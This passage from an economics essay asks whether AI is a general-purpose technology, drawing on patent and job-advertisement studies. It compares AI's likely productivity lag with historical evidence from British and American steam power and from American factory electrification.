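To show that AI leads to further innovation, Baily and colleagues start with ChatGPT. Before it, people could use OpenAI's language models only through computer programs or a website for developers. Later examples include assistants built into office software, tools that help robots map their surroundings, and AI agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Most of these products come from AI and software companies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third property concerns innovation in the sectors that use a technology, so a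 new kind of insurance policy would be better evidence than a new chatbot.

The evidence is more direct for software companies, which are themselves large users of AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who used generative AI experimented more with unfamiliar code libraries (collections of ready-made components) and combined libraries in ways nobody had tried before.

Patents cover more industries. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, examined American patents granted from 1990 to 2019. They measured growth by the number of AI patents each year, and complementarity by how many other technical fields those patents also belonged to. For breadth of use, they looked at which fields the later patents citing AI patents came from:

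*generality = 1 − Σ(each field's share of the citations)²*

If all the citations come from one field, generality is 0. If they come equally from four fields, it is 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75. (The calculation leaves out citations from a patent's own field.)

Hötte and colleagues repeated the tests with four ways of deciding which patents concern AI. The smallest set had about 67,000 patents and the largest about 595,000, and only 1.36% of all the patents identified appeared in all four sets. In every set, the AI patents showed the three properties more strongly than the average patent did. But AI patenting was speeding up in two of the sets and slowing down in the other two, so the result for growth depends on what counts as AI. The smallest set, which came from a simple keyword search, gave the strongest results, possibly because its keywords favoured deep learning, the branch of AI that was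 then growing fastest.

More recent patent filings suggest that AI is reaching more industries. Scherer (2026), in *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach*, says that filings have spread from software companies to utilities and manufacturers. WIPO (2026), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that generative AI is now used commercially on a large scale in a growing range of industries.

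### A test using job advertisements

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses job advertisements instead of patents, drawing on 202 million American advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. Patents record inventions but not whether anyone adopts them, and it can take a decade for enough later patents to cite them. Job advertisements appear earlier, because a firm usually looks for people with the right skills before it has anything to patent.

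Goldfarb and colleagues compared 21 technologies that the research company Gartner had listed as emerging at some point since 1995. These included machine learning (the method behind modern AI), robotics, cloud computing, blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology and quantum computing. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly job advertisements for each technology were spread across industries. The coefficient is 0 if every industry has the same share and 1 if one industry has them all.

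| Property | Measure | Machine learning in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Spread of all advertisements across industries | Behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and one other technology |
| Continuing improvement | Number of research jobs | First |
| Continuing improvement | Research jobs as a share of the technology's advertisements | Over 10%, a high share for such a common technology |
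| Innovation in user sectors | Spread of research jobs across industries | First |

Only machine learning ranked near the top on both research counts. It also did better overall than telecommunications, which Goldfarb and colleagues used as a benchmark because other researchers had already called it a general-purpose technology. The comparison is imperfect because telecommunications was a much older technology. Blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology looked unlikely to qualify as general-purpose technologies in their current form.

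Goldfarb and colleagues also checked their measures against similar ones based on patents. The job-advertisement measures helped predict the patent measures five years later, even after allowing for earlier patents.

One limit of the test is that a research job requiring machine learning may involve using it without improving it, as a biologist can use a microscope without improving microscopes. The test also ranks technologies without setting a score at which one counts as general-purpose. Machine learning would not have looked like a general-purpose technology in 2010, so a low rank may only mean that a technology is young. Because the data end three years before ChatGPT appeared, machine learning's high rank reflects an earlier generation of AI.

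### Inventions in the method of invention

Some economists make the separate claim that AI is an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research itself more productive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain the idea by comparing the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb was an ordinary innovation, whose direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had it. The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology and raised growth for longer. The microscope made research more productive, so scientists could make more discoveries each year.

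Suppose research raises an economy's output per hour by 1% a year. A better light bulb raises that output by 5% once, while a better microscope makes research 20% more productive, which raises growth to 1.2% a year. The microscope's contribution is smaller at first, but it overtakes the light bulb's after about 25 years and reaches about 10% after 50. This assumes that new ideas do not become harder to find. If they do, the extra growth gradually fades.

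A technology can be both general-purpose and a method of invention. Vannuccini and Prytkova say that a general-purpose technology gives its users more reason to innovate, while AI can also do some of the inventing, for example by searching through possible drugs. Baily and colleagues describe four ways in which generative AI could help researchers:

- It can sharpen blurred images and fill in missing data.
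- It can analyse large collections of text.
- It can draft grant applications and literature reviews.
- It can simulate patients, materials or factories, which reduces the need for laboratories.

The evidence that researchers use AI is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more productive. Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude than of employment. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors. Baily and colleagues also point to a rise in AI patents, but a patent for a better AI system doesn't show that AI helped to invent anything. They do not settle whether AI-written drafts save time once the time people spend checking them is counted.

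They also note a dispute over whether AI models learn how the world works or only a collection of useful shortcuts. Learning only shortcuts could limit what the models discover. The OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry shows that AI can produce new knowledge, at least in a field that needs no experiments. The effect on output could still take many years to appear, and faster research adds very little to output by 2030 in any of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

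### Doubts about the category

David and Wright warned in 1999 that lists of general-purpose technologies had grown too long, and the lists have not become shorter. Baily and colleagues reproduce one with 16 entries, starting with the domestication of plants about 11,000 years ago. Vannuccini and Prytkova found that researchers had also proposed carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA. The economic historian Alexander Field asked in 2008 whether economic history needs the concept. Historians don't need it to explain how electric motors changed factories, so the category is useful only if it helps us predict something.

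It is also hard to say where one technology ends and another begins. Goldfarb and colleagues could not separate machine learning from five related technologies, including data science and language processing, because employers often asked for several of them in the same job advertisement. They concluded that the general-purpose technology was likely the group as a whole. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, leave open whether AI is a new technology or a further stage of computing.

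That question affects growth forecasts. Baily and colleagues suggest that the gains from earlier software may be fading. If so, generative AI has to make up for the lost gains before growth can rise. For example, if computing used to add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth and its older forms now add 0.2, AI that adds 0.3 points would only return growth to its earlier rate.

Vannuccini and Prytkova would put AI in a different category, the "large technical system", whose parts depend on one another and develop together. AI needs algorithms, computing power and data, and each industry wants different improvements. Makers of self-driving cars want chips that use little energy, while hospitals want algorithms whose answers can be explained. Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that firms can usually do the same work in other ways, so AI fails a stricter definition under which a general-purpose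 technology must have no close substitutes.

Their description of AI is convincing, but AI could still be a general-purpose technology. Electricity also needed power stations, cables and motors that developed together. Requiring that a technology have no close substitutes would exclude the early steam engine, which competed with the waterwheel. Their category does point to a different cause of delay, though. They expect AI's use to be delayed while its producers gather data, chips and skilled staff, whereas the usual theory expects delay while users reorganise. Better and cheaper AI could shorten the first kind of delay without shortening the second.

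Nogay proposes a test that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently AI makes decisions and one for how deeply it is built into infrastructure. Manufacturing gets 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and finance gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. These scores are illustrative rather than measured, and Nogay doesn't say what score would be enough. Under this test, better AI counts for little unless it is built into infrastructure, so the test can't help settle whether better performance alone would bring large gains.

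### Is AI different because it can think?

Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, expects AI to become a general-purpose technology but to displace more workers than earlier ones did. Earlier technologies also created new kinds of work, but AI might do some of the new work too. Suppose AI displaces 40% of all workers and new occupations could employ 30%. If AI can do two-thirds of the new work, only 10% of all workers find new jobs, and the net loss is 30% instead of 10%. Trajtenberg therefore recommends encouraging inventions that extend people's abilities over those that replace people.

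Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI with writing. They express the productivity of mental work as

*P = A × Cᵅ × Kᵝ × Eᵞ*

where *C* is people's mental capacity, *K* is the knowledge available to them, *E* is their effort and *A* covers other influences. Writing and printing increased *K*. Fang and colleagues argue that AI multiplies *C* and *E*. If the three exponents are each one third, doubling *K* raises productivity by 26%, while doubling both *C* and *E* raises it by 59%. The equation illustrates their claim but doesn't test it, because they assume AI's effects instead of measuring them.

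Computers took over some mental work, such as arithmetic. AI can do much more, including some of the work of adapting a business to AI, whereas a steam engine could not redesign the factory around it. *The impact of artificial intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, a 2024 OECD paper, likewise emphasises that AI can act on its own and improve itself, which could speed up innovation. Past lags may therefore be a poor guide to AI, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argued, however AI is classified.

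### What the label can predict

Even if AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers, three examples are little basis for estimating how long its effects will take. If the delays for all four technologies were random draws from the same unknown range, AI's would have a one-in-four chance of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest.

The label is also a poor guide to the size of the gains. Researchers have usually identified general-purpose technologies only after they had spread and changed the economy. The historical examples therefore leave out promising technologies that never did so, which makes their average gain too high an estimate for a new candidate.

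Agrawal and colleagues recommend looking at what each technology makes cheaper. Firms have to work out how to use any general-purpose technology, but which firms gain most and what they have to change depend on the benefits of the particular technology. The internet, for example, made communication cheaper. They return to a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, which compared internet adoption in large cities with adoption elsewhere.

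| | Communication with other workplaces | Communication within a workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Little expertise needed | Email and web browsing: more common in smaller places | Internal web pages: no consistent difference |
| Much expertise needed | Online sales: no consistent difference | Company-wide planning systems: more common in large cities |

Cities had more people who could install complicated systems, but firms in remote places had more to gain from communicating with distant customers and suppliers, so they adopted the simplest internet tools sooner. The cost of adapting a business to the internet therefore explains only part of the pattern of adoption.

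Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that AI makes prediction cheaper, and give an example from emergency medicine in which an AI system estimates each patient's risk of a heart attack. The hospital can send the patient home, do a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, which is more invasive and costs about $28,000 but is definitive and lets doctors treat a blockage at once. Doctors and hospital administrators weigh the drawbacks of unnecessary tests differently. Agrawal and colleagues assign rough, invented values to each outcome and calculate what each side would prefer.

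| Predicted risk | Doctors prefer | Administrators prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sending the patient home | Sending the patient home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterisation |
| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

About 15% of the patients now need treatment, and the two sides agree to start with a stress test. With these values, they disagree when the predicted risk is between about 19% and 62%. An AI system that identifies a group of patients with a 50% risk therefore creates a dispute, and the hospital may have to change its billing or its legal protection for doctors before using the system. A system that could identify patients with a 99% risk would avoid the dispute, so better performance would remove the need for that reorganisation. In Agrawal and colleagues' example of the tightly integrated retailer, by contrast, even perfect predictions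 added nothing until the stockroom had access to them.

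## What steam power shows

Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity about a century after James Watt improved the engine. Engines may have been too expensive to run until then, or mill owners may have had good engines but needed decades to reorganise production around them. British records of engine costs support the first explanation. American records of factory work show that powered machinery accounted for less than half of the labour time saved in factories.

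### Cheaper power and new uses

Thomas Newcomen's engine condensed steam inside its cylinder, so the cylinder cooled with each stroke and had to be reheated for the next. This used a huge amount of fuel, but that mattered little at a coal mine. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution*, the first Newcomen engine pumped water from a coal mine in Dudley in 1712.

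The engineer John Smeaton measured fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle in 1769. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that a bushel of coal lifted an average of 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot. If a bushel weighed 84 pounds, the engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work that one horsepower does in an hour). Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate chamber, so the cylinder stayed hot. Smeaton found that Watt's engine burned 8.8 pounds per horsepower-hour, half as much as his best Newcomen engine, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018).

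Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives typical figures for each generation of engine. (The paper has "per year" where it must mean "per hour".)

| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Where it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before Watt | 30 lb | Mainly mines |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | Also some textile mills near coalfields |
| High pressure, mid-nineteenth century | 5 lb | Textile mills more generally |
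| Very high pressure, early twentieth century | 2 lb | Almost all British industry |

An invented example shows why fuel use determined where an engine was profitable. Suppose a 20-horsepower engine runs for 4,000 hours a year. A Newcomen engine would burn 1,071 tons of coal, which costs £107 at a mine where coal is 2 shillings a ton, but £536 in a town where it is 10 shillings. In the town, Watt's engine would burn £223 of coal and a high-pressure engine £89. The high-pressure engine therefore costs less to fuel in the town than the Newcomen engine does at the mine.

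Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Textile mills had less to gain from saving coal, and high-pressure engines were not profitable there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* gives somewhat higher costs but a similar fall, from about £24–25 for Watt's engines to just under £15 by the 1840s for compound engines, which expand the steam in more than one cylinder.

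The use of steam power tracked its cost. In 1830, steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain. By 1870, water supplied 230,000 horsepower and steam more than 2 million.

### How much steam added to British growth

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker in two parts. The first is capital deepening, which is the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners. From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year, but the owners' share of income was only 0.4%, so capital deepening contributed about 0.02 percentage points a year.

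The second part is the saving from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 after allowing for inflation. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts made similar calculations for railways.

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
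|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830 because it was not yet widely used. Stationary steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital, and water power was still good value for many users. Productivity growth sped up during the industrial revolution, and *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes all of the acceleration to new technology, but only a small part of it to steam.

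The published version of the steam study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), concludes that steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) reports that, on the study's figures, steam accounted for two-fifths of British labour productivity growth between 1850 and 1870.

The delay in Crafts's figures for steam is mostly a delay in performance gains, while engines were still expensive to run. The calculation for stationary engines compares the cost of the same amount of power from older and newer engines. Any extra output from rearranging a mill would appear in the productivity of the rest of the economy, which Crafts did not divide up. People sometimes use this work to argue that reorganisation takes time. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites it for the slow effect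 of steam and then explains that the full benefits required moving workers into factories, which may be true but which Crafts did not measure.

Railways are harder to classify. They carried goods more cheaply than canals and wagons, which was a performance gain for anyone sending goods. But they also required inventing a new product around the engine, with its own track, signals and timetables. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of steam's total contribution between 1850 and 1870.

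Crafts also considered whether steam made other industries more productive in ways the calculation misses. Before 1850 the effect was probably negligible, because inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Crafts thought the effect might have been much larger after 1850, partly because of an American engine.

### The Corliss engine and the move to cities

Steam supplied only about 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1838, and it overtook water in the late 1860s. In New England, where good water sites were plentiful, it did so only in the mid-1880s. *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2001) attributes much of the change there to an engine that George Corliss began building in the late 1840s.

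The Corliss engine automatically adjusted how long steam entered the cylinder on each stroke. Customers testified that this cut their fuel costs by a third or more, although they were supporting Corliss's request for a longer patent. The engine also kept a steady speed when the load changed, so fewer threads broke. A textile manufacturer in Pittsburgh thought this probably saved as much money as burning less coal. Both were performance gains, because the mill could get them without changing the rest of its work.

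The engine also gave factories more choice of location. A water-powered mill had to stand beside a suitable stream, but a steam-powered one could be in a city, close to workers, suppliers and customers. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg compared the locations of 257 buyers of Corliss engines with those of more than 4,700 water-power sites. Of the 87 places with a Corliss engine, 95% were urban, compared with 26% of all American towns. After 1870, the population of counties with at least ten Corliss buyers grew 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year faster than that of counties with none. Counties with many watermills grew more slowly than average.

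Places that were about to grow may have attracted the engines. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg tried to rule this out by predicting each county's number of customers from its characteristics in 1850. The estimated effect stayed about the same size but became less certain.

A better steam engine let factories move to cities, and the move brought a gain from reorganisation. We can't tell how large that gain was, because population growth doesn't measure how much more a mill produced per hour after moving. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also looked for inventions that the engine had prompted in the industries using it, but found no "smoking gun".

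### Timing the same work by hand and by machine

In 1894 the US Congress ordered a study of how machinery affected labour. Government agents recorded every step in manufacturing 626 products, both by an artisan's "hand" methods and by "machine" methods in a modern factory. The results appeared in 1899 and were so complicated that statisticians of the time could not calculate an average.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the survey in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* and found that factories needed about a seventh of the labour time that artisans did. Factory workers also specialised more, typically doing one task each instead of two. About 16% of factory labour went on tasks that artisans had not done, such as tending the steam engine, supervising and inspecting.

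To make men's laced shoes, a shoemaker performed 72 tasks and the factory performed 173, of which 80 used steam power. The shoemaker carved a wooden form, called a last, to fit each customer's feet, which took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. Most of the time saved on lasts came from changing the product, because the factory did not make shoes to measure.

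Other savings came directly from power. Artisans trimmed leather with a hand-held knife, while factory workers held the shoe against a fast powered blade. Some machines also removed a step. One heavy sewing machine attached the sole and secured the shoe's supporting shank in a single operation, where the shoemaker had needed two.

### How much of the saving came from power

*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) separates the effect of powered machinery from the other effects of factory production. It compares 4,405 operations that artisans and factories both performed to achieve the same result. On average, the factory needed 17% of the artisan's time, although it used steam or water power in only 55% of these operations.

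Factories saved a great deal of time in unpowered operations as well as powered ones, so power does not explain the whole difference. Within the same product, using power cut the time for an operation by a further 65%.

Atack and colleagues worked in logarithms, which turn proportional savings into amounts that can be added:

- The average fall in the logarithm of time was 1.761.
- Power accounted for 1.037 of the fall in each operation that used it. Since 55.2% of operations did, its average contribution was 0.572.
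- Dividing 0.572 by 1.761 gives power 32.5% of the gain.

Power made work about 1.8 times as fast and everything else made it 3.3 times as fast, which multiply to the nearly sixfold gain. Power's one-third share comes from measuring the gain in logarithms. If we measured hours saved instead, the share would depend on the order of counting, as it did for the two changes in the claims office. Power's share would be 53% if we counted it first and 16% if we counted it last.

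The estimate could also be too high, because owners probably installed power where they expected it to save the most time. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues gave an expert in the history of technology a list of the words that described the hand operations, such as "cutting", "sewing" and "overseeing". Without consulting the survey, the expert judged which activities it was possible to mechanise by 1900. Atack and colleagues then used only the differences in power use that these judgements predicted. Power's share fell to 23.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 34%.

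A further calculation, with 3,876 of the operations, looks at what else might explain the gain.

| Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Powered machinery | 34.6% |
| Finer division of labour | 16.3% |
| Production in large volumes | 2.4% |
| Shorter working days | 2.6% |
| Older records for hand work | 9.5% |
| Better quality of some handmade goods | 0.5% |
| Not explained by these factors | 34.1% |

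Division of labour and large volumes are the clearest signs of reorganisation, and together they account for about 19% of the gain. Atack and colleagues don't claim these figures show cause and effect. The records of hand work were on average 27 years older than those of factory work, so part of the gain may come from better materials or hand tools. The unexplained third could include more of these improvements, as well as kinds of reorganisation the survey did not record.

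Powered machinery also explains little of the shift from skilled artisans to less skilled workers. Atack, Margo and Rhode, in *Deskilling*, put its share at only 7–15% of the shift in the survey.

These figures describe the factories that the agents chose, which were among the most modern of the time and not a random sample. They also count only the labour of making the product, not the hours that other people spent mining coal and building machines, so the saving for the whole economy was smaller.

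### Would factories have reorganised without steam?

The British evidence on timing favours the performance reading, because steam engines existed for more than a century before they had much effect on growth, and the effect came when power became cheap. The American evidence supports the reorganisation reading's claim that a new source of power is only part of what makes a factory productive. But it doesn't show that the other two-thirds or more came from reorganisation. It also doesn't show how long reorganising took, because the survey compares two methods of production without following any firm over time.

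It is also unclear how much of the reorganisation depended on steam. Workers can divide up a job without an engine. Atack and colleagues think that better transport was critical, because it let factories sell to larger markets and made specialised work worthwhile. Much of that transport was by rail, so steam may have encouraged the division of labour through the railways. Steam engines in factories may have encouraged it too, since a large engine driving many machines through shafts and belts was profitable only if there was enough work for them. The calculation leaves out both effects when it estimates the gains from power. On the other hand, some powered machines could work only because managers had already divided the job into simple, repetitive steps, and the calculation attributes the whole extra saving in those operations to power.

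To separate the effect of power from the effect of dividing up the work, we would need artisans who had power but kept their old methods, and factories that divided up the work but had no power. Every factory in the survey used power for at least some operations. A few artisans also used power, mostly from waterwheels, but Atack and colleagues left their products out to get a cleaner comparison between hand and machine work.

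## What factory electrification shows

The owners of many early electric factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. Manufacturers only later designed factories around the motor.

### Four ways to drive the machines

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' reports from the time to describe how American factories changed between 1880 and 1930. They drove their machines in four ways, which overlapped for decades:

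1. A steam engine or waterwheel turned "line shafts", long metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.
2. An electric motor turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.
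3. Each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could stop one department while the others kept running, and could build departments at any angle to one another. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had workshops in six wings, which would have been hard to drive by belt from one main shaft.
4. Each machine had its own motor. Without shafts and belts overhead, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and move materials by crane. Buildings could also be lighter, because their roofs no longer had to hold up the shafts.

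Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of motors in American manufacturing with those for productivity.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machines | Under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Change in output per hour worked over the previous ten years | +15% | +14% | +12% | +72% |
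| Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years | −10% | −15% | −18% | +52% |

Electric motors' share of factory power capacity rose by 28 percentage points in the decade to 1919 and 25 points in the decade to 1929, but output per hour rose six times as much in the second decade. If replacing steam with electricity had been enough to raise productivity, much of that increase should have come in the first decade.

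Devine's explanation is that motors on individual machines became common only in the 1920s. Nobody recorded how many factories used each arrangement, so he inferred this from other evidence. Engineers were still recommending group motors for many uses in 1926. Toolmakers were slow to design machines with built-in motors. Many factories also had no cheap electricity to buy until the utilities grew. In 1909, manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%.

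The capacity figures probably exaggerate how much of the work motors did by 1929. A motor for one machine has to handle that machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only has to handle the group's average load plus a margin. Giving every machine its own motor therefore often took five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same work.

### Cheaper power and extra output

Devine estimated that driving the machines, including equipment and upkeep as well as energy, accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of production, and probably about a twentieth. Halving this cost would therefore have cut total cost by about 2.5%. Many factories probably saved less. Changing from steam-driven shafts to group motors typically reduced coal use by 20–25%, but energy was at most about 3% of total cost, so the coal saved was worth less than 1% of total cost.

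The reported gains in output were much more impressive. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had said about electric driving. They had often found that output rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

We can compare a 2.5% saving in cost with a 25% rise in output by working out how each changes the cost of 100 parts. Suppose a factory makes 100 parts for $100, of which $50 pays for materials, $5 for power to drive the machines, and $45 for workers, machines and space. Halving the cost of power reduces the total to $97.50. If instead the same workers, machines and space produce 125 parts, materials and power cost a quarter more, so the total is $113.75, or $91 per 100 parts. The extra output saves 9% per part, more than three times as much as halving the cost of power.

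Some manufacturers said that saving power was not their main reason for installing electric motors. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed them even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

There are good reasons to doubt that the average factory gained 20–30%. The figures were manufacturers' own estimates, and satisfied customers were probably more likely to present theirs at engineering meetings. Some of the claims came from people selling electrical equipment, such as an engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company who said that customers who had bought motors to save coal were finding larger "indirect savings". In 1901, motors supplied only a small part of factory power, so the firms that already had them may have been those with the most to gain. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's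 research body, funded Devine's study.

Some of the extra output came from better performance rather than reorganisation. Belts slipped under heavy loads, which slowed the machines, and workers often had to leave their work to change a machine's speed. Giving each machine its own motor kept the speed steady and made it easier to adjust. The steadier speed of the Corliss steam engine was also a performance gain.

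Other improvements did require rearranging the factory. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building once it no longer had to place them around shafts. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. A layout that halved this work would have cut the wage bill by about 10%. Devine doesn't divide the extra output between the two kinds of gain, but his evidence makes it very unlikely that cheaper power alone produced most of it.

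### Why productivity jumped after 1919

The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in a 1990 article comparing electricity with computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer essay on the same subject, he suggests that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He thought this was partly because the usual statistics recorded electricity's early effects poorly, but most of his explanation concerns the slow change from one system of production to another.

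David and Wright emphasised that replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. An invented example shows what could overcome this obstacle. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric factory would cost $86,000 a year to run, including $4,000 for purchased power, plus $15,000 a year in interest and depreciation on the building. The total would be $101,000, so the owner saves $1,000 a year by keeping the old factory. A firm that needs a new factory anyway would choose the electric one.

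If the price of electricity then halves, the new factory's total cost falls to $99,000, and replacing the old one becomes profitable. Power is a small part of costs in this example, but the owner gets the other savings only if power is cheap enough to justify the new factory. Higher wages would also favour the new factory if it needed fewer workers.

Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914–1917, as companies built larger power stations and joined local networks together. State regulation helped by freeing the companies from the control of individual towns. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. Wages rose because it stopped during the First World War and new laws then restricted it permanently. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50–70% higher relative to other prices than a decade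 earlier. The 1920s were also a good time to invest, so firms built many new factories.

Total factor productivity in manufacturing then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, all except transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Fifteen of 17 groups needed less capital per unit of output by the end of the 1920s, although the amount had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that had electrified more tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital.

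Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause, but electricity was not the only candidate. David and Wright also give an important role to wages and new ways of managing workers. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods spread during the 1920s, as did machines for moving materials, many of which did not depend on electrified factories. David and Wright treat these as contributing to electrification, but some could equally well be separate innovations that would have raised productivity anyway.

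Growth accounting, which divides growth among its possible sources, gives a rough estimate of electricity's share. Damron reports that David's 1990 article and a 2019 study by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. If that productivity grew by 5.3% a year, electricity contributed about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. That is a large effect, but at least half of the growth had other sources. These estimates don't show how much of electricity's contribution came from reorganised factories, or why it didn't come sooner.

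### Places with cheap electricity gained early

If the delay came mainly from the difficulty of reorganising, factories with early access to cheap electricity should also have waited a long time for higher productivity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with census figures for manufacturing industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage because electricity was at first difficult or expensive to send over long distances.

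Such counties may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways, so Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little. The heavy users had more to gain from cheap electricity. If it raised productivity, the gap between the two groups should therefore have changed more near a hydroelectric plant than elsewhere.

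Electrification raised output per worker more in industries that used more energy, and the difference was already visible by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant had raised output per worker about 10% more in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than in one at the 25th. Fiszbein and colleagues found no such gains before electricity reached manufacturing.

Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries near these plants were also using more capital and employing people in a wider range of occupations, with relatively fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers. Fiszbein and colleagues think cheaper energy may explain much, but not all, of the productivity gain. Their results weaken the claim that reorganisation has to take decades, because these firms began reorganising soon after they had a good reason to.

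When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without using differences in location, they found the familiar long lag. Both results can be true because most factories did not yet have cheap power. Those that did could gain within a few years while the national figures hardly moved.

However, the method misses gains that all industries near a power plant shared. Suppose electricity let every factory in a county raise output by 10% through a better layout, whatever its energy use. The gap between industries would stay the same, so the comparison would show no effect. The method is therefore better at detecting the benefits of cheap energy than those of reorganisation, and its estimate does not measure electricity's total effect.

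### Following individual factories

Damron's data come from North Carolina, where a state agency published reports on individual factories. They cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. During those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, and the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%. (Some mills used both.)

More productive mills may have been more likely to buy motors. Damron therefore compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, and used mills that had not electrified to account for changes that affected all mills. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to the others. Damron describes the gains as large and comparable to those from steam.

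Electrified factories also used more capital and energy, but this explained relatively little of the rise in output per worker. They did not switch to better products or run more night shifts, two other benefits people had attributed to electricity. Either a better layout or steadier machine speeds could explain much of the rest. The evidence therefore supports a large effect of electricity on the factories that adopted it, but does not show how much of that effect came from reorganisation.

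Damron also examined which factories were slow to electrify:

- Water-powered factories were less likely to electrify than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had already spent heavily on water power.
- Factories owned by individuals or partnerships were less likely to electrify than those owned by corporations, which could probably raise money more easily.
- Factories more than about 30 km from a hydroelectric plant did not benefit from being near one, since the grid did not yet reach far.

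The first obstacle fits David's account of old plants that were still worth keeping. The other two would have delayed electrification even if every owner had known how to arrange an electric factory.

### Did other countries gain as much?

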